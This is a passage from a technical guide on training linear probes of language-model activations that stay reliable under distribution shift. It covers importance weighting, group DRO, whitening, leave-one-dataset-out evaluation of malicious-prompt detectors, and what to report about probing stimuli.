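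The researcher has to estimate the weights. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) estimates the ratio of the query density to the observation density directly, because estimating the two densities separately and dividing them works poorly. Another simple way is to train a classifier to tell queries from observations, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an activation a probability $c$ of being a query, the weight is $c/(1-c)$, so a probability of 80% becomes a weight of 4. The researcher can also apply the same weights to the probe's errors on held-out observations to estimate its error on the queries.

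The method fails when the observations do not cover the queries. If the observations in the example ranged only from 0 to 1.5, the weighted line would have a slope of 2.5 instead of 3. If they stopped at 1, every weight would be zero.

Sparse coverage is almost as bad, because a few observations then carry most of the weight. A common measure of how many observations still count is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

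where $w_i$ is the weight of observation $i$. Suppose both sets follow normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction, but the queries' average lies 0.1 standard deviations away along each direction. With 20 directions, about 82% of the sample still counts. With 4,096 directions, the fraction is about $e^{-41}$, so a single observation would usually have nearly all the weight. Estimating the weights from a few main directions avoids this but ignores any shift along the others.

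Weights can also have no effect when the classes are separable, because they do not change the widest-margin direction that an unregularised logistic probe approaches. Separable classes are common; Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable in the training data.

Importance weighting cannot correct for conditional shift. In the earlier example of a confound, the concept $c$ and the confound $s$ agreed in 90% of observations, and the best probe was $2a_1 + 2.2s$. If they agree in only 10% of queries, weighting emphasises observations in which $a_1$ and $s$ have opposite signs, but it doesn't change the probability of each label given the activation. The probe already matches those probabilities exactly, so weighted fitting returns the same probe, which is right on 51% of queries.

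### When only the kinds of query are known

A researcher with no queries may still be able to list the kinds that could occur, such as statements with and without "not". Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible query distributions and looks for the probe that does best on the worst of them:

$$\min_w \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_q[\ell(w; a, y)].$$

In group DRO, the researcher labels the observations by group, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The researcher can therefore minimise the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{Q}$ by minimising the largest group loss, without knowing the proportions.

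For example, suppose $y = x^2$ and 90% of the observations lie in $[0, 1]$ and 10% in $[1, 2]$. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 1.62, with an average squared error of 0.039 in the first interval and 0.285 in the second. The worst-group line, which minimizes the larger of the two errors, has a slope of 2 and an error of 0.089 in both intervals. Its average error on the observations is higher (0.089 instead of 0.063), but it stays the same whatever proportion of the data comes from each interval.

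Oren, Sagawa and colleagues applied this idea to training language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). A model trained on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, but 43 when nine tenths of its training text was news. The researchers automatically sorted the sentences into ten topics. They then trained the model to do well on the worst mixture of topics, with each topic's share capped at a fixed multiple of its share of the training text. With a factor of five, a topic that makes up 10% of the training text can make up at most half of the mixture. This lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on restaurant reviews and by about 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training text.

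Oren and colleagues' method depended on meaningful groups. When they allowed any set of sentences to count as the worst group, perplexity rose above 80, because that group could consist of garbled sentences. Similarly, the hardest stimuli in a probing dataset may be the mislabelled ones.

They also had to correct for difficulty. News is harder to predict than reviews even for an ideal model, so training to minimize the highest loss across topics focused almost entirely on news. To correct for this, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on that topic. A probe needs a similar correction if one group has noisier labels than another. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that a group with very noisy labels can make the learner overfit the noise.

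Worst-group training can also handle a known confound. If the researcher forms one group for each combination of $c$ and $s$, the best probe in the example becomes $2a_1$, which is 84% accurate in every mixture. The method requires only that the distribution within each group stay the same, which it does even though a new mixture is a conditional shift in the activations.

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, measured the gain for whole image networks on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and on CelebA, a collection of faces in which blond hair is much more common among women.

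| Dataset and training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 68% | 89% |
| Waterbirds, known groups | 86% | 89% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 40% | 96% |
| CelebA, known groups | 89% | 93% |

The best method that had to find the difficult cases without group labels reached only 73% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 56% in CelebA.

A simpler form of the idea applies directly to probes. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps a network's features fixed and fits a new linear classifier to data in which every group is equally common. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes a procedure in which the researcher keeps all of the smallest group, draws the same number at random from each of the others, computes the activations and fits a penalised logistic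 regression. With 1,000 observations from the confound example, this leaves about 50 in each of four groups and discards about 800. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the success of such retraining mainly to better balance between groups in the retraining data.

The main drawback of group DRO is its need for group labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes are required for every training and validation example. The paper also warns that a large network can memorise the small groups. A probe with more weights than stimuli can do the same, and the largest group loss on the training stimuli is then close to zero however badly the probe generalises. A strong penalty helps, as does measuring the group losses on held-out stimuli.

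The guarantee is also limited to the groups in the data. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains that worst-group training is optimal for targets that are mixtures of the source groups. If the groups are unrelated to the shift that later occurs, they protect against the wrong shift, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), and very small groups give unreliable loss estimates.

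### When nothing is known about the queries

A researcher who has no information about the queries can still look for weaknesses in the probe. The most direct way to rule out a confound is to balance the data so that every combination of the confound and the concept occurs equally often. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) shows why this is necessary. When all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, a probe on the small model Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. Adding female professors and male nurses until all four combinations were equally common would make gender useless as a cue.

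Crossing also addresses the exclusive-or problem. If the concept $c$ and the presence of "not", $b$, are independent and half the statements are true, the correlation between $c$ and the XOR, $-cb$, is minus the average of $b$. This correlation is zero if half the statements contain "not", but 0.8 if only a tenth do, so a few negated statements are not enough.

A full cross of the concept with ten two-valued features has 2,048 combinations. Assigning each feature at random needs fewer stimuli, and with 1,000 of them the chance correlations are only about 0.03. Kumar did this partially by adding varied writing styles to the training data. Crossing controls only for the features that the researcher has listed.

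Paired stimuli can remove the influence of features the researcher has not identified. The researcher writes two versions of each stimulus that differ only in the concept, keeps each pair together when splitting the data, and trains the probe on the difference between the two activations. If each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the concept and a part that depends on everything else, the subtraction cancels the second part.

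Changing only the concept is difficult. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" differ in truth, but also in how closely the two places are associated. In von Klinski's tests, the probe trained on paired replies had a similar weakness, failing when truth conflicted with obedience. Pairs also don't solve the XOR problem if none of them contains "not", so they work best in a crossed design.

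Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose whitening the activations, which requires neither a list of confounds nor extra labels. Whitening rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. An ordinary regularization penalty then no longer biases the probe toward directions of high variance.

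Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on artificial data in which a confound matched the concept 90% of the time and was five times as large. An ordinary probe relied heavily on the confound, while a probe on whitened data was almost perfect even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than observations. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks. It helps when confounds lie along high-variance directions but can hurt when the concept does. With few observations it also amplifies noise, so the researchers adjusted their variance estimates.

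### Leaving out whole datasets

A researcher with several datasets for the same concept can test a probe on each one in turn after training it on the others. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. On three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

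This test catches a probe's reliance on regularities of a source, including ones that nobody has noticed. The datasets had many such regularities, and a classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. The effect of excluding a source from training varied widely between datasets. The probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on attempts to extract a password, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another collection of attacks.

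*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends deciding what will be new when the model is in use and choosing the split to match. If a probe will be used on new languages, the researcher should leave some languages out of training. Fomin also left out entire categories of attack, and accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. The two datasets of harmful requests resembled each other, so leaving out only one had overstated how well the probe would handle a new kind of prompt.

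The number of datasets limits the precision of the result, and adding prompts from the same datasets does not help. Fomin's scores on 17 datasets (originally 18, but Fomin merged two) ranged from 43% to almost 100%. If a future source were another random draw from the same population as these datasets, its score would have a 1 in 18 chance of falling below the lowest of the 17, but nobody knows whether real queries come from that population.

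A probe's score on the left-out datasets is too optimistic if the same score was used to choose the layer. A nested procedure avoids this by choosing the layer within each training set, leaving out its datasets one at a time. With 17 datasets and seven candidate settings, this takes $17 \times (16 \times 7 + 1) = 1{,}921$ fits.

Leaving out datasets measures the problem but does not solve it. Fomin tried seven remedies, which changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Giving every dataset equal total weight lowered accuracy by one point. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset raised accuracy on one collection by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests that these directions also carry information about malice.

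### Comparing the probes themselves

A good score on a left-out dataset does not show that the probe's direction is stable. To test stability, a researcher can train a separate probe on each dataset, as Azizian and colleagues did, and correlate the probes' scores on a common set of stimuli. The correlation between probes trained on two halves of one dataset serves as the noise baseline.

Fomin compared weights instead. He left out one dataset at a time, divided each sparse autoencoder feature's new weight by its original weight, and took the smallest ratio for each feature. This ratio was at most one half for 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features. But removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features replaced them. An unstable weight is therefore a reason to distrust an explanation based on that feature, but it does not show that the feature causes the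 probe's errors.

Probes can also agree closely on the wrong direction if all their datasets share a confound, as Nyoma's did with the fiction-game template.

### Declining to judge

All of these tests take place before the queries arrive. With a Bayesian probe, the researcher can also check each query individually and withhold the prediction if its posterior variance is too high. To set the limit, the researcher computes the variance for held-out observations and chooses the value that 5% of them exceed. If 40% of the queries exceed this limit instead of about 5%, this also shows that the distribution has changed.

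This procedure detects queries along directions the observations did not cover, provided the prior keeps the weights there uncertain. A linear probe is safer because Izmailov and colleagues found problems in nonlinear networks. The procedure does not detect familiar activations with new labels, so in the confound example the probe would decline few queries and get about half of its answers wrong.

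### Matching the model's training data

Ramaswamy advises choosing probing data that resemble the model's training data. This suits one purpose, explaining how the model handles its usual inputs. It is often impossible, though, because developers disclose little about their training data, as Vargas and colleagues note. The advice also helps little in choosing statements or conversations to probe a language model trained on much of the web.

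For a detector, the distribution of queries matters more than the distribution of the model's training data. A misuse probe, for example, has to work on the requests users send, even if such requests were rare in the training data. When the two distributions differ and the researcher knows something about the queries, the probing data should cover the queries.

### What to state about the stimuli

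Readers can judge how far a probing result extends only if they know what the stimuli were. A report should state:

- where the stimuli came from, who selected them and by what rule, and whether a stimulus's label affected its selection;
- how many stimuli of each kind there are in each class, such as the number of true and false statements with and without "not", since these counts reveal confounds that totals hide;
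- what never varies, such as the language, template, system prompt or range of lengths;
- who or what supplied the labels, how often they are wrong, and whether the errors mostly go in one direction;
- how many stimuli occur in more than one dataset (Fomin found that 10.5% did, all of them harmless prompts, so copies can remain in the training data when one dataset is left out);
- how the researchers split the data and chose the layer, penalty and threshold, with a separate score for every dataset left out;
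- which queries the conclusion is meant to cover, and what share of them the probe declines to judge.
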